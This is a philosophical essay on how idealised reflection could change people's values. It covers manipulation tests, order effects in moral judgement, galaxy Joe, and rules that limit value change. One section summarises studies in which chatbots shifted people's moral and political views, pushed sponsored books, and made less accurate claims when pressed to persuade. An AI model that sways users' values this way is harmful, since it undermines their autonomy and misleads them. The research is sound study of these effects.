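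A subjectivist should also worry less than a realist about fitting a theory to intuitions. If there is no independent truth about populations, it is sensible to adjust a theory until it captures what you care about. But the result is then valuable only relative to people who care about the same things. In a follow-up post, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill accepts that some readers think Homogeneity is the best possible future, and that they probably won't find his view very persuasive. He asks them whether they would want to spend a very long life repeating their single best moment, even if they never got bored. He thinks most people wouldn't, and he sees no deep reason to treat variety between lives differently from variety within one.

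Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse without making anyone's better. MacAskill replies that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any intrinsic value in art, knowledge or the natural environment. This reply will persuade people who already think those things have intrinsic value, but Thornley can consistently deny that any of them do.

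Another reader has the opposite worry to the Cosmos Institute's. On the saturation view, whether it is good to create a certain kind of life can depend on how many similar lives exist on distant planets. This violates separability, the principle that people whose lives are the same in both options shouldn't affect which option is better. The reader is less comfortable giving up an abstract principle like this than concrete judgements about the repugnant conclusion or a universe of copies. MacAskill would rather give up separability, which he thinks anyone who values variety has to do. He and the reader could agree about everything the view implies and still disagree about whether to accept it.

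## Which arguments and experiences should be allowed to change someone's mind?

MacAskill asks his critics whether they would want to repeat their best moment for a very long time, hoping that imagining it will change what they value. Arguments, books and experiences often change people's values, and an idealisation procedure has to specify which of them are allowed to. Carlsmith describes two cases where this is hard to decide.

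Suppose a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Joan, who gives a tenth of her income to charity and thinks of herself as an altruist, learns that it would do the same to her. She could see the change as brainwashing, or see the novel as offering a more compelling vision of life than her own. She knows that she would take the more favourable view after reading it, but that doesn't settle whether she should read it.

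In the other case, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to think that being in it is the highest good. They change their minds because their brains receive very strong reward signals, of the same kind they get from travel, good food and romantic love. Joan cares about many things besides pleasure. If she tried the machine and stopped caring about them, she might have become addicted, or she might have found out how good pleasure can be.

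Moral realists may find these cases just as hard to judge, but they can explain what would make one answer correct. If an orator convinces Joan that two plus two is five, she has gone astray because it is four. If the novel converts her to egoism and egoism is false, she has gone astray in the same way. Idealising subjectivists have no such fact to appeal to, so they have to decide whether a proper idealisation includes reading the novel before they can know whether egoism is right for her. Requiring full information doesn't avoid this decision. Someone who knows everything presumably knows what is in every novel, so anyone who sets that requirement is assuming without argument that Joan ought to read this one.

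### Four tests for manipulation

We might recognise manipulation by asking whether the influence would have succeeded whatever its content. If a pattern of pixels could make Joan believe anything its designer chose, it seems a dubious source of values. But Carlsmith points out that people become attached to their home towns in a similar way. Someone who grew up in Leeds and loves it would probably have loved Lyon if she had grown up there, and hardly anyone would want to remove this attachment from her idealised self. The usual objection to such influences is that they don't reliably lead to the truth, and a subjectivist can't make that objection about values.

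The test also fails to exclude the novel, because a novel on an unrelated subject, such as beekeeping, wouldn't have made anyone an egoist. It gives no clear answer about the bliss machine, because strong enough reward signals could probably make people value almost anything, but the people in this case come to value the bliss they actually felt.

Another test is whether the person would reject the influence if she learned how it worked, as Betty would reject her enthusiasm for her cause. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to this test. About 2,000 people chose a book, many of them with help from a chatbot that was trying to sell them sponsored titles. The experimenters then revealed which books had sponsors and the study's purpose, and let people choose again. Where the chatbot had tried to persuade people, the share choosing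 a sponsored book fell by about five percentage points, so some people rejected the influence once they understood it. Those who kept a sponsored book may have really wanted it, or may just have got used to the idea of owning it.

However, people can reject good influences for bad reasons. A man might drop a sound argument as soon as he learns that a political opponent thought of it. People can also fully understand a bad influence and still give in to it, like a gambler who knows how slot machines keep him playing. The novel may have no hidden mechanism to reveal. Explaining to Joan how the author makes selfishness attractive would probably put her off if she hadn't read the novel yet, but would probably not change her mind if she had.

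We could instead ask whether Joan would approve of the influence beforehand. She wouldn't, so her idealised self would never read the novel. But suppose a slave-owner knows that Frederick Douglass's account of his life as a slave would turn him into an abolitionist, and refuses to read it for that reason. If advance approval is necessary, his idealised self never reads the book and goes on approving of slavery. Advance approval also isn't enough to make an influence acceptable, because someone could agree to an hour in the bliss machine out of curiosity and then never want to leave.

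Asking about general policies instead of particular books doesn't solve this problem. Joan may approve of reading widely but disapprove of reading things that will destroy her altruism, and reading the novel fits both descriptions.

The last test is whether she approves afterwards. This is very easy to pass, because people are usually glad of whatever gave them their new values. Egoist Joan is pleased that she read the novel, and people in the machine are delighted with it. The test also excludes some good ways of changing one's mind. A woman who learns how a slaughterhouse works may stop enjoying meat and wish she had never found out, even though she learned only facts and reasoned well about them.

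Combining the tests doesn't help much. If a person has to approve of an influence both before and after it changes their mind, the test rules out the novel's effect on Joan, but it also rules out Douglass's effect on the slave-owner. If approval at either time is enough, the test allows almost any successful conversion.

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor, a moral antirealist, imagines a sweet so delicious that many people would abandon all their other values to eat more of it. To them, this might feel like being convinced of a morality centred on sweets, while everyone else would think something had gone wrong. Gloor suggests that such influences exploit the design of our minds rather than revealing what we truly want. This sounds right, but the bliss machine and romantic love also rely on the design of our minds. I suspect outsiders are so confident that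 something has gone wrong mainly because they don't think any sweet could be worth that much.

The four tests are still useful because they identify things that many people mind, such as being influenced by someone with a hidden purpose or losing what they love. A subjectivist can reasonably exclude an influence from Joan's idealisation because she minds it. But another altruist may mind only deception and be willing to let an honest book make her selfish, in which case her idealised self should read it.

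### How the order of arguments can determine the result

Even if Joan hears only arguments that she is happy to hear, her values could still be path-dependent, which means that the values she ends up with depend on the order in which she hears the arguments.

A very simple model shows how this can happen. Joan considers principles one at a time. She accepts a principle if it seems plausible and doesn't contradict anything she has already accepted, and she never goes back. She finds both of these principles plausible when she considers them separately:

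- P: It is always wrong to kill an innocent person.
- Q: It is right to kill an innocent person if this is the only way to save five others.

She accepts whichever of P and Q she meets first, and then has to reject the other. In either order, she considers the same two principles and makes no mistake by the rules of the model. If there were ten such pairs, each independent of the others, she could end up with any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of principles.

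Francene's preferences between cities work similarly. Suppose she considers her three preferences one at a time and keeps each one that fits into a ranking with those she has already kept. She keeps the first two and gives up the third. She could consider them in six orders, and two of these lead to each of the three consistent rankings. If she considers her preference for Los Angeles over New York last, for example, she gives it up and New York comes first.

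In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, Christian List proves a more general result about processes in which earlier decisions constrain later ones. He distinguishes two kinds of path dependence. The strong kind occurs if and only if a person's initial dispositions violate a consistency condition. Joan's do, because she is disposed to accept both P and Q. The weaker kind occurs if and only if a person's initial dispositions meet this condition but she isn't disposed to accept everything that follows from what she is disposed to accept.

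For example, a man might be disposed to accept that he should prevent terrible things when he can do so with little sacrifice, and that giving to a certain charity would do this, but have no opinion about whether he should give. If he considers the premises first, he is then committed to the conclusion that he should give. If he starts with whether he should give, he leaves the question open and never draws the conclusion, even after he accepts the premises.

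Letting people go back would fix this weaker problem, because the man could return to the question of giving and see what follows from his premises. It wouldn't fix Joan's, because when she returns to P and Q she still has to give one of them up, and she may favour the one she has held in the meantime. If so, order matters because she had an inconsistency and no settled way of resolving it.

Natalie Gold and Christian List think this also explains why people respond differently to different descriptions of the same choice. On their account in *Framing as Path Dependence* (2004), the description affects which background considerations a person takes up first. Reading that 200 people will live might make her think she shouldn't gamble with lives she can save for certain, while reading that 400 will die might make her think she shouldn't condemn anyone to certain death. She may find both thoughts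 plausible, but the one that comes first settles her choice.

This gives a lot of power to anyone who controls the order. In the published version of his paper, List notes that path-dependent decisions are vulnerable to strategic agenda-setting. Someone who wanted Joan to accept Q would only need to mention it before P, without lying to her or hiding P from her.

### Order effects in professional philosophers

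Real people can do better than Joan in the model, because they can reconsider. The evidence, much of it from the trolley problem, suggests that philosophers may not be especially good at this. In the switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the push case, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. Most people think pushing is worse.

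Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases like these in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. People who saw the push case first tended to condemn both pushing and diverting the boxcar. Those who saw the switch case first tended to approve of diverting it, but many still refused to approve of pushing.

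The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of philosophers accepted it if they had seen the switch case first, compared with 46% if they had seen the push case first. When a second pair of cases pointed the same way, the figures were 70% and 28%. They were 62% and 29% among philosophy PhDs who specialised in ethics or considered themselves competent in it. All the philosophers had seen every case before answering, so the groups differed only in the order.

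In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would reduce these effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone saw the switch case and either the push case or a version in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor. They rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The table shows how many people gave both actions the same rating.

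| Cases and group | Switch case first | Switch case second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and switch, everyone | 24% | 45% |
| Trapdoor and switch, everyone | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The order effect was larger among the ethicists, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable, and there was no sign that expertise reduced the effect. Philosophers who said they had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were no less affected. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. The philosophers were also sensitive to wording. In a variant of Kahneman and Tversky's problem, 79% chose the gamble when the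 options mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when the options mentioned lives saved.

However, the order of the cases no longer affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect. 59% accepted it when the switch case came first, and 62% when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest several differences between the studies that might explain this, but for now there is much weaker evidence that order changes people's principles than that it changes their judgements about cases. Later studies have confirmed the effects on judgements, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

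The average ratings also suggest that order doesn't affect every judgement equally. The rating for diverting the boxcar went from 3.2 when people saw that case first to 4.2 when they saw it second, while the rating for pushing the man went only from 5.5 to 5.2. In the simple model, whichever judgement comes first is kept, but real people seem to keep their strong judgements in either order and adjust the weak ones.

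It is hard to know how much of the order effect would remain after idealisation. The participants who reflected most spent a minute or two on each case. An idealised self could think clearly about the cases for years and go through them in both orders, and the order might then stop mattering. But some people in these studies had already spent years thinking about problems like the trolley problem, and they were no less sensitive to order.

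### How easily can an AI adviser change someone's values?

Gloor imagines people reflecting with the help of a superintelligent AI adviser. Current chatbots are much less capable, but they can already change people's moral judgements.

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which forbid certain harmful acts even when they would do more good than harm, and the other from utilitarian ones. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. In half of the dilemmas, a rule against harm conflicted with the greater good, and in the other half the harm did too little good to be worth it. The researchers compared answers to the two kinds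 of dilemma to measure deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately.

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other inclination roughly unchanged. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues think the participants had internalised the arguments. That may be right, but the participants were judging the same 20 dilemmas for the third time, so some may simply have remembered their previous answers.

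A second experiment, with 274 Americans, also asked about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots hadn't discussed. The deontological chatbot increased people's deontological inclinations, and the analysis linked this increase to a lower stated likelihood of voting for each of the 11 policies, from abortion rights to restrictions on guns. The increase in utilitarian inclinations had no detectable effect of this kind. The experiment measured only stated intentions about imaginary votes, so it doesn't show whether anyone acted differently.

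*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot led the same people to judge some acts less harshly and others more harshly. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The chatbot then argued for leniency on acts they had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts they had rated below 5. The ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. The ratings it tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot didn't change significantly.

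Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people give them again, which would look like persuasion in this design. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check on this, because they concerned acts already rated near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also found that people rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing than the neutral one, and concluded that people hadn't noticed its influence. But someone could notice that a chatbot was trying to influence her and still not find it especially convincing.

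The chatbot used different arguments in each direction, so I don't think its ability to push people either way means that its influence fails the test about content. Jurors who heard only the prosecution would lean differently from jurors who heard only the defence, even if both lawyers argued honestly. The problem is that each juror heard only one side. An idealisation procedure could require Joan to hear both, but it would then have to specify how much time each side gets and who speaks first.

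The largest of these studies suggests that chatbots persuade people mainly by giving them information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. People's opinions moved by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers simply asked the models to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 points when they asked for facts and evidence. Models told to appeal to people's own moral values, or to ask about their experiences and listen sympathetically, were less persuasive than models given the simple instruction. In a follow-up with one model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

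Idealisers want people to respond to information, so this result seems encouraging for them, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A procedure with full information would correct the false claims. But an adviser can also mislead someone with true claims by choosing which ones to mention, and someone who can't keep every fact in mind at once will always have to rely on a selection of them.

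Warning people that a chatbot will try to persuade them reduces its influence, but only up to a point. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing that a chatbot intended to persuade people reduced its effect by about 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. Just labelling it as an AI didn't make them more alert to persuasion. In experiments in three countries, described in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, brief conversations moved voters towards the candidate they liked less, even though they knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade you doesn't tell you how far to discount its arguments, and if they are good, you may be right not to discount them at all.

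### Gloor's place to think

Gloor would like to do his own reflecting somewhere like a cosy mansion by a lake in a forest, with an AI adviser that knows all the schools of philosophy and tries not to favour any of them. The adviser could also run experiments with copies of the person reflecting, for example to find out what that person would value after reading Peter Singer after a certain blog instead of before it.

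Setting up such a place requires many judgement calls, which Gloor thinks could affect the result. Some of these worries become less serious if Joan can try several arrangements and compare what her copies conclude. If the copies all remain altruists, she has good reason to think the differences between the arrangements don't matter. If they disagree, she learns that her values depend on the arrangement, but she still doesn't know which one to trust.

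The order of the arguments is the easiest thing to vary, though she couldn't try every order, because even ten arguments can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways. Suppose she tries a thousand orders, and 600 copies end up as altruists and 400 as egoists. If she goes with the majority, her decision partly depends on which books she put in the library, since adding another book in praise of altruism might have produced 700 altruists.

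The adviser could vary its wording too, and describe every choice in terms of both deaths and lives saved. But it would have to decide which descriptions to try and how to summarise the results, and both decisions could influence her. She could use several advisers built by different people, which would reveal the slant of any one of them but not a slant they all share. Gloor suspects that complete neutrality is impossible, because nobody can do philosophy without some method, and choosing a method means taking a position.

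Joan also has to decide whether to have company. Years alone might make her lonely and bored, which could distort her conclusions. If she invites friends, she may adopt some of their values out of sympathy or to impress them. She can send some copies to the lake alone and others with friends or strangers, then compare their conclusions to see how much company matters. But she can't treat the solitary copies' conclusions as an uninfluenced standard, because solitude influences them too.

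Competition is similar. Gloor takes up a suggestion by the writer Wei Dai that ordinary discussion is partly a contest in which people show off their intelligence, loyalty or wealth. Without the contest, people might think more carefully, but they might also adopt extreme values they could never bring themselves to live by. Joan could test this by returning some copies to ordinary life and seeing whether they keep to their conclusions. She would still have to decide whether failing to live by a value is a reason to give it up or just weakness of will.

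The absence of urgent causes is harder to deal with. Gloor quotes Nate Soares on the desperation of wanting to work on the world's hundredth biggest problem and having to leave it because 99 others are bigger. Feelings like this lead some people to build their lives around helping others. At the lake, the outside world is paused and nobody needs rescuing, so Joan might come to think of morality as an interesting long-term project. Gloor leaves open whether this would be a better or worse way to think about it.

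The adviser could put a copy of Joan in a simulated famine, but the copy would feel the urgency only if she believed that people were really starving. She would then be wrong about the most important fact of her situation, and an idealised self is supposed to have full information. If the adviser told her the truth, the urgency would disappear. Vivid memories of real famines might bring some of it back, but remembering an emergency is different from being in one. So Joan can compare different orders of reflection, but she can't compare reflection with and without urgency if her copy knows that the world is on pause.

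Copies of a person might help with the novel and the bliss machine. Gloor warns that someone who only wanted to learn about pleasure could spend centuries in simulations and forget her ideals. Joan could avoid this risk herself by sending a copy into the machine and staying outside. Copies can write up what they learn, and Gloor would let a person hand the final decision to a copy whose insights can't be put into words. He also warns that some copies may not want to take part.

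But Joan already knows that a copy who reads the novel will come back an egoist. If the copy's report explains the appeal of egoism well enough for Joan to judge it, the report may convert her just as the novel would. If it leaves the appeal out, she learns very little. She may decide not to read the report in order to protect her altruism, which Gloor thinks is reasonable for people who distrust their ability to resist changes they don't want. Or she could ask another copy to study the best replies to the novel and write a second report, but she would then have to choose which report to read first.

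## How far may reflection move someone from where they started?

Joan can refuse to read about the novel because she can guess how it would change her, and she understands both altruism and egoism. But an idealised self could have values that the actual person can't even describe. Carlsmith expects this if the idealising procedure includes full information. No human brain could hold every relevant fact, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a computationally optimal brain the size of a galaxy.

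Galaxy Joe shows the present Joe his ideal world. Complicated patterns of light bounce between microscopic, mirror-like machines that seem strangely to flow. The machines are computing something the present Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal, though he thinks it is a bit like happiness and tries comparing it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Joe can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He leans towards the puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculously bad mistake.

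Joe knows that he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the procedure that created him, but this isn't very reassuring, since Joan would also agree with the novel if she read it. Joe wants to know whether galaxy Joe has noticed something precious or has gone wrong, and on an antirealist view there is no independent fact about value that could settle this. The case shows that giving someone full information is a far bigger change than telling a man that his gin is petrol, and that she may be unable to recognise the result as an improved version of what she cares about.

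The story doesn't show that galaxy Joe is wrong. A four-year-old can't see why her mother enjoys string quartets, but that doesn't make the mother mistaken. Our distrust of galaxy Joe also depends heavily on the details of the story. If he had wanted puppies too, with a few odd improvements, most people would probably trust him, even though his brain would be just as big. Carlsmith thinks different ways of creating a fully informed Joe could lead to very different values, and he doesn't claim that every such Joe would prefer the mirrors.

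Carlsmith doesn't think idealisers need a being like this to still be Joe, because some looser psychological continuity might be enough. He is more worried about applying the same exercise to other creatures. Examples include asking what an ant would value if it had full information, or deciding whether to put your dog Fido down by consulting a galaxy-sized being that used to be Fido. We could describe such a being, but it seems strange to give it much authority over what is good for the dog. Carlsmith calls this a hazy worry rather than a precise objection, and asks what makes humans different.

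One difference is that people have views about how they would like to change. Joe wants to understand things better, while Fido has no opinion about becoming wiser. A subjectivist can therefore say that some idealising follows from Joe's own attitudes. But Joe may want to understand things better without wanting all the changes that would turn him into galaxy Joe.

### Small steps or a fixed limit

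Suppose we could measure the distance between two sets of values in units. A stepwise rule would allow any change of at most one unit, provided that the person endorses it as they are just before the change. After 100 steps, they could be 100 units from where they started. A fixed limit of 10 units would rule out any values farther than that from the starting point, however the person reached them.

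Take the slave-owner who refuses to read Frederick Douglass, and suppose that his reflection could lead him through these views. The distances are invented.

| Distance from start | His view |
|---|---|
| 0 | Owners may treat their slaves as they like |
| 8 | Slavery is acceptable, but cruelty to slaves is wrong |
| 20 | Slaves' children should be born free |
| 40 | All slaves should be freed immediately |
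| 70 | Killing animals for food is wrong |
| 100 | Galaxy Joe's world is better than any human society |

Under the fixed limit, the slave-owner becomes a kinder slave-owner but goes no further. Under the stepwise rule, he can come to support abolition after 40 steps, which most readers will welcome. But the rule doesn't require him to stop there, and if he endorses each further step, he ends up preferring the mirrors.

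The stepwise rule protects him from being pushed into a change he rejects at the time, but it doesn't protect any particular value or ensure that, when he started, he would have approved of the end point. The slave-owner at 0 would probably be appalled by his abolitionist self, even though each self in between was willing to take the next step. An abolitionist could also move the other way, first allowing an exception for prisoners of war, then one for debtors, and so on back to 0. A fixed limit would stop her at 30, where she would still want slaves' children to be free.

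The stepwise rule also blocks sudden changes. If Douglass's book would take the slave-owner from 0 to 40 in one evening, he can't read it as part of his idealisation, even though 40 smaller changes could get him to 40. A patient manipulator could therefore satisfy the rule more easily than an honest writer with a shocking story.

A fixed limit also has the odd effect of restricting people who reason consistently in one direction more than people who drift at random. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse picture moral reflection as at least partly a random walk. If each of 100 one-unit steps were equally likely to go forwards or backwards, people would typically end up √100 = 10 units from the start (the root mean square), and about 54% of them would go beyond 10 units at some point. Someone who kept finding good reasons to move in the same direction would end up 100 units away.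 A limit of 10 would therefore stop about half of the people who drift, but it would stop everyone who follows a long, consistent line of argument, and leave them much further from where they would otherwise have ended up.

Both rules also need a way of measuring distance. If we count changed opinions, the slave-owner might become an abolitionist by changing only a few. If we measure how much of his life and income he would have to give up, he would have to move very far. The same numerical limit could allow the change on one measure and forbid it on the other.

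The example makes the stepwise rule look better because we already agree with abolition. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it is not surprising if people today prefer modern values to older ones, since the same history produced both the values and the people judging them. We have good reason to want the slave-owner to use the stepwise rule, but he could reply that this is because we like the result. Still, modern readers have reason to be wary of fixed limits on their own reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. If that is a moral catastrophe, someone who eats chicken may need to move more than 10 units to see it.

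### Being open-minded and reaching an answer

Neither rule distinguishes between values someone holds firmly and those she is unsure about. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor describes a range of strategies that do. Towards the conservative end, a person guards some opinions against change, and Gloor calls these convictions. Towards the open-minded end, she puts off forming convictions and tries to learn as much as possible without favouring any view. Many people would be somewhere in the middle. For example, someone might be certain that she wants to help others but have no settled view about population ethics.

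Gloor thinks both extremes are a bad idea for the vast majority of people. Someone at the conservative extreme has made up her mind about everything, so she gains nothing from reflecting. That position would make sense only if her values were already complete, and most people's values aren't. Most people may care about doing good impartially, for instance, but Gloor thinks there are several equally defensible ways to apply that idea to populations of different sizes.

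Someone at the open-minded extreme has to choose whom to reflect with, which experiments to run and whether to alter her own mind before she can start. These choices already involve convictions about how to reflect. If she is qualified to make them, Gloor asks, why isn't she also qualified to form some moral convictions? She may even be better at forming moral convictions, since people have more experience with basic moral questions than with planning a series of thought experiments in virtual reality. A very long and strange process is also dangerous, because she might have a breakdown or adopt some values on impulse just to get it over with.

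This is a convincing argument against complete open-mindedness, but it doesn't show how many convictions she should start with. She could make the few decisions needed to begin and leave everything else open. Gloor's point about experience is also less convincing in cases like the slave-owner's. He had been around slavery all his life, and this probably made his judgement of it worse. Gloor doesn't think one place on the range is correct for everyone. He expects people to differ because of their intellectual histories and how badly they want a settled answer, and he notes that people can't always choose whether to feel convinced.

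Any strategy for reflection must become more conservative as it approaches an answer, because the purpose of reflecting is to reach one. Someone who remains equally willing to reconsider everything either never finishes or ends up with whatever she happens to believe when she runs out of time. A moral realist should form convictions when she can see which principles are correct. An antirealist may never reach that point, and may have to settle the matter by committing to something. Gloor thinks people partly discover their idealised values and partly create them.

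She can become more conservative with each step and still travel almost any distance, depending on how quickly the maximum step shrinks. Suppose we change the stepwise rule so that each maximum step is 90% of the previous maximum. She can then never move more than 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units, which is the same as the fixed limit. At 99% the limit is 100 units, and at 97.5% it is 40, so the slave-owner would keep getting closer to abolition without reaching it. If the maximum steps were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, there would be no limit, although it would take more than 12,000 steps to travel 10 units.

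### Does reflective equilibrium move people far enough?

Critics of reflective equilibrium have usually worried that it moves people too little. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, illustrates the worry with an example from Stich and Nisbett. A gambler keeps betting on 23 at roulette because it hasn't come up for a long time. He adopts the principle that an outcome becomes more likely the longer it fails to occur. His bets fit this principle, which also explains them, so he seems to have reached equilibrium without correcting his mistake. Learning some probability theory would upset his equilibrium, but it is less clear what would upset the equilibrium of a slave-owner who has found principles to match his prejudices.

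Researchers in Bern and Karlsruhe who work on the formal model of reflective equilibrium have used simulations to investigate this question. For comparison, Freivogel designed a deliberately conservative procedure called streamlining. Someone following it first drops as few of her initial commitments as she can to remove any conflicts. She then takes as her theory a smallest set of the remaining commitments that implies all the rest, and accepts whatever else follows from it. She never considers a principle that she didn't already believe, so she mostly tidies up her opinions. An even simpler procedure keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent, and otherwise drops one at random.

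Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, compared the model with these procedures in 11,250 set-ups, combining 225 sets of arguments, 25 sets of initial commitments and two sets of weights. He measured how far people moved from their initial commitments, whether inconsistencies survived, and how simple the final theories were. With one set of weights, the model did worse than streamlining on distance and worse than the random procedure on inconsistencies, and its theories were about as simple as the streamlined ones. With the other set, it did better on all three measures. The weightings that did well gave a lot of weight to account (how well the theory fits the person's commitments) and systematicity, which leaves little for faithfulness to the person's initial commitments.

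Freivogel's thesis gives a more detailed picture of which weightings are promising, although it selects them by whether people reach full equilibrium and not by how far they move. In 276,000 set-ups, he looked at the processes that ended with the highest possible score. When account had more weight than faithfulness, 74% of these end points were full equilibria on average, compared with 13% when it didn't. The share rose to 93% when account had more than three times as much weight. The weightings he chose for further simulations include these:

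| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium isn't too conservative, at least with suitable weights. Unsurprisingly, people move further when they get less credit for keeping their initial views. But this wasn't guaranteed, because someone might have been able to make her views coherent and systematic without changing them much. The simulations are some evidence that looking for a good theory changes people's views more than removing inconsistencies does.

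The sentences in these simulations have no content, so moving further counts as an improvement only if we assume that the initial commitments were bad. That assumption is reasonable for the gambler and the slave-owner, but Joan might think that a method that moved her less was better.

Baumberger and Brun describe equilibrium as a balance between a "conservative" pull from a person's initial commitments and a "progressive" pull from her epistemic goals. In the formal model, the conservative pull gets stronger as she moves away from those commitments. With seven sentences, giving up the first of her initial commitments lowers her faithfulness score by 1/49, and giving up the fifth lowers it by a further 9/49. This is a compromise between the two rules about distance, since no particular change is forbidden but each one needs a better justification than the last. The slave-owner therefore needs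 the strongest reasons for the final steps towards abolition.

### What a present self owes a later one

People's values can also change a great deal without much reflection. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person something she couldn't have learned in any other way and also change what she cares about most. Becoming a parent can be like this, and so would becoming a vampire. People normally make big decisions by imagining how each option would turn out and how much they would value it. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire can't imagine the result, and she doesn't know whether to judge it by her human values or her vampire ones. Paul suggests that she instead ask herself whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become. On this approach, she doesn't have to defer to the values she would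 have as a vampire, and she may decline to find out.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew explains that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He would now dislike having less time for his friends, but he has watched other people become parents and come to value time with their child more. He discusses a reply to Paul that says someone who doesn't know how much she would value a new life can treat this as another uncertainty, and estimate it from what has happened to other people. Paul objects that this way of choosing is inauthentic. Joe has a more practical problem, because he has no evidence about how people have fared after becoming the size of a galaxy.

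Pettigrew's solution is to give every self some weight. In his example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. At present, conservation would suit her well and police work would frustrate her. But people tend to absorb the values of their profession, and if she joined the police, she would come to care more about conformity. Police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation would suit her now.

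Suppose Aneri now rates conservation at 7 and police work at 4, but would come to rate police work at 7.5 if she joined the police. If she chooses conservation, her values won't change, so it scores 7 overall. If her present values have a weight of w and her later values have a weight of 1 − w, police work scores 4w + 7.5(1 − w) = 7.5 − 3.5w. This is higher than 7 only if w is less than 1/7, so Aneri should join the police only if she gives her present values less than a seventh of the total weight. The calculation assumes that a 7 means the same to both selves, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether such comparisons are possible.

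Doing what one's later self will approve of can be a bad mistake. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't swap them for the healthy child she could have had. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, even though she has an excellent reason to wait.

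Cheragh has an idea for a novel that would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise her standards, and she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Similarly, reflection might make a person so much better at philosophy that she no longer trusts the arguments that originally changed her mind.

These cases support giving a later self some say, but they apply less well to an idealised self. Aneri's police self would have to go to work every day, which is a good reason to consider what that self would want. Galaxy Joe is usually hypothetical, so if Joe creates the puppies, nobody experiences galaxy Joe's disappointment. The best reason to listen to galaxy Joe is that he knows more, which is a reason to ask for his advice rather than to balance his interests against Joe's. If Joe were really going to undergo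 the procedure, Pettigrew's approach would apply more directly, and galaxy Joe might deserve a lot of weight because he would be around for a very long time.

### Is it a mistake to ignore your reflective self?

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today wouldn't follow their reflective selves. They guess that people would mostly reject the idea of reflecting on what is good as confusing, assume that it wouldn't change their views, or find their reflective self undesirably alien. People may be more flexible than this conjecture suggests, since many adults have values that would have horrified them at fifteen and don't regret it. But their values changed gradually, and few fifteen-year-olds would have agreed to follow their fifty-year-old selves.

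MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. After countless years of reflection, you might be unable to justify caring more about your partner than about anyone else, and want to spend the money differently. Most people would surely still buy the present, despite what their reflective self would recommend.

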